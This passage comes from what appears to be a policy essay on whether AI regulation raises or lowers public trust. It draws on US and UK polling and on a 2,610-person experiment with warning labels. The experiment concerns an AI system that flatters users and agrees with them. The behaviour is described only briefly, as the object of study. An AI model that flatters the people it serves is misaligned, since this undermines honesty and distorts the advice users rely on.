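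Lighter regulation has not preserved trust either. According to The Next Web, a 2026 poll by the research firm Public First found that the balance of positive over negative feelings about AI in the US had fallen from strongly positive to barely positive in two years. The federal government removed most of its few AI rules in that period. In the UK, which has no general AI law, the balance among 18-to-24-year-olds fell from 62% in 2023 to 46% in 2026. In a University of Pennsylvania survey, nearly two-thirds of Americans, including majorities in both parties, thought the government had done too little to regulate AI (Weingarten, 2026, *Most Americans say government regulates AI ‘too little,’ survey shows*).

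The Pew, Eurobarometer and Pennsylvania surveys all came before the US government withdrew two Anthropic models in June 2026 and before developers disclosed that summer's testing incidents. Even with a new survey, researchers would find it hard to separate the effects of the withdrawal and the disclosures, because they happened within a few months of each other. Researchers could compare Claude users, who lost a product, with other people, but only 6% of American adults used Claude in February, or about 300 people in Pew's sample. With groups that small, a change of less than about eight percentage points between two surveys could be due to chance.

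### Do strict rules alarm or reassure?

Strict rules might reduce trust, because people who see a warning on a product or hear that a model needs government approval may conclude that it is risky. *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (2026) reports the closest experiment, which involved 2,610 people and an AI system that tended to flatter its users and agree with them. Some people saw no label, some saw a basic notice that they were dealing with AI, and others saw a warning about the flattery, with or without a description of its effects.

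Both warnings lowered trust in the system's morals and performance by 0.11 to 0.18 standard deviations. Even with the largest drop, a random person who saw the warning would report more trust than one who saw no label about 45% of the time. The warnings also made people slightly less likely to say they would return, but had limited effect on how far they followed the AI's advice. The basic notice had no detectable effect. This suggests that the EU's requirement that people be told they are talking to a chatbot won't stop many of them from using it, though it may not make them more careful either.

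If an explicit on-screen warning has such a small effect, a law that most people have never heard of probably alarms or reassures very few. So neither theory explains much of what has happened to trust so far.

Visible enforcement could have a larger effect, and it could raise or lower trust. If the EU's AI Office ordered a company to withdraw a model, some people would conclude that AI is dangerous and others that someone is now checking it. The history of online shopping seals somewhat supports the idea that enforcement can reassure people, provided they have years to learn what a mark means. Unlike a general promise of safety, enforcement can also identify which product failed. If users then move to safer products, the public benefits even if average trust in AI falls.

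The AI Office's first major decision will be a chance to test this. Pollsters could prepare by asking the same questions every month in the EU and the UK, where people use many of the same products under different regulators. They should ask separately about the model under review, its competitors, the companies and the AI Office. They should also check whether people's use of each product changes.
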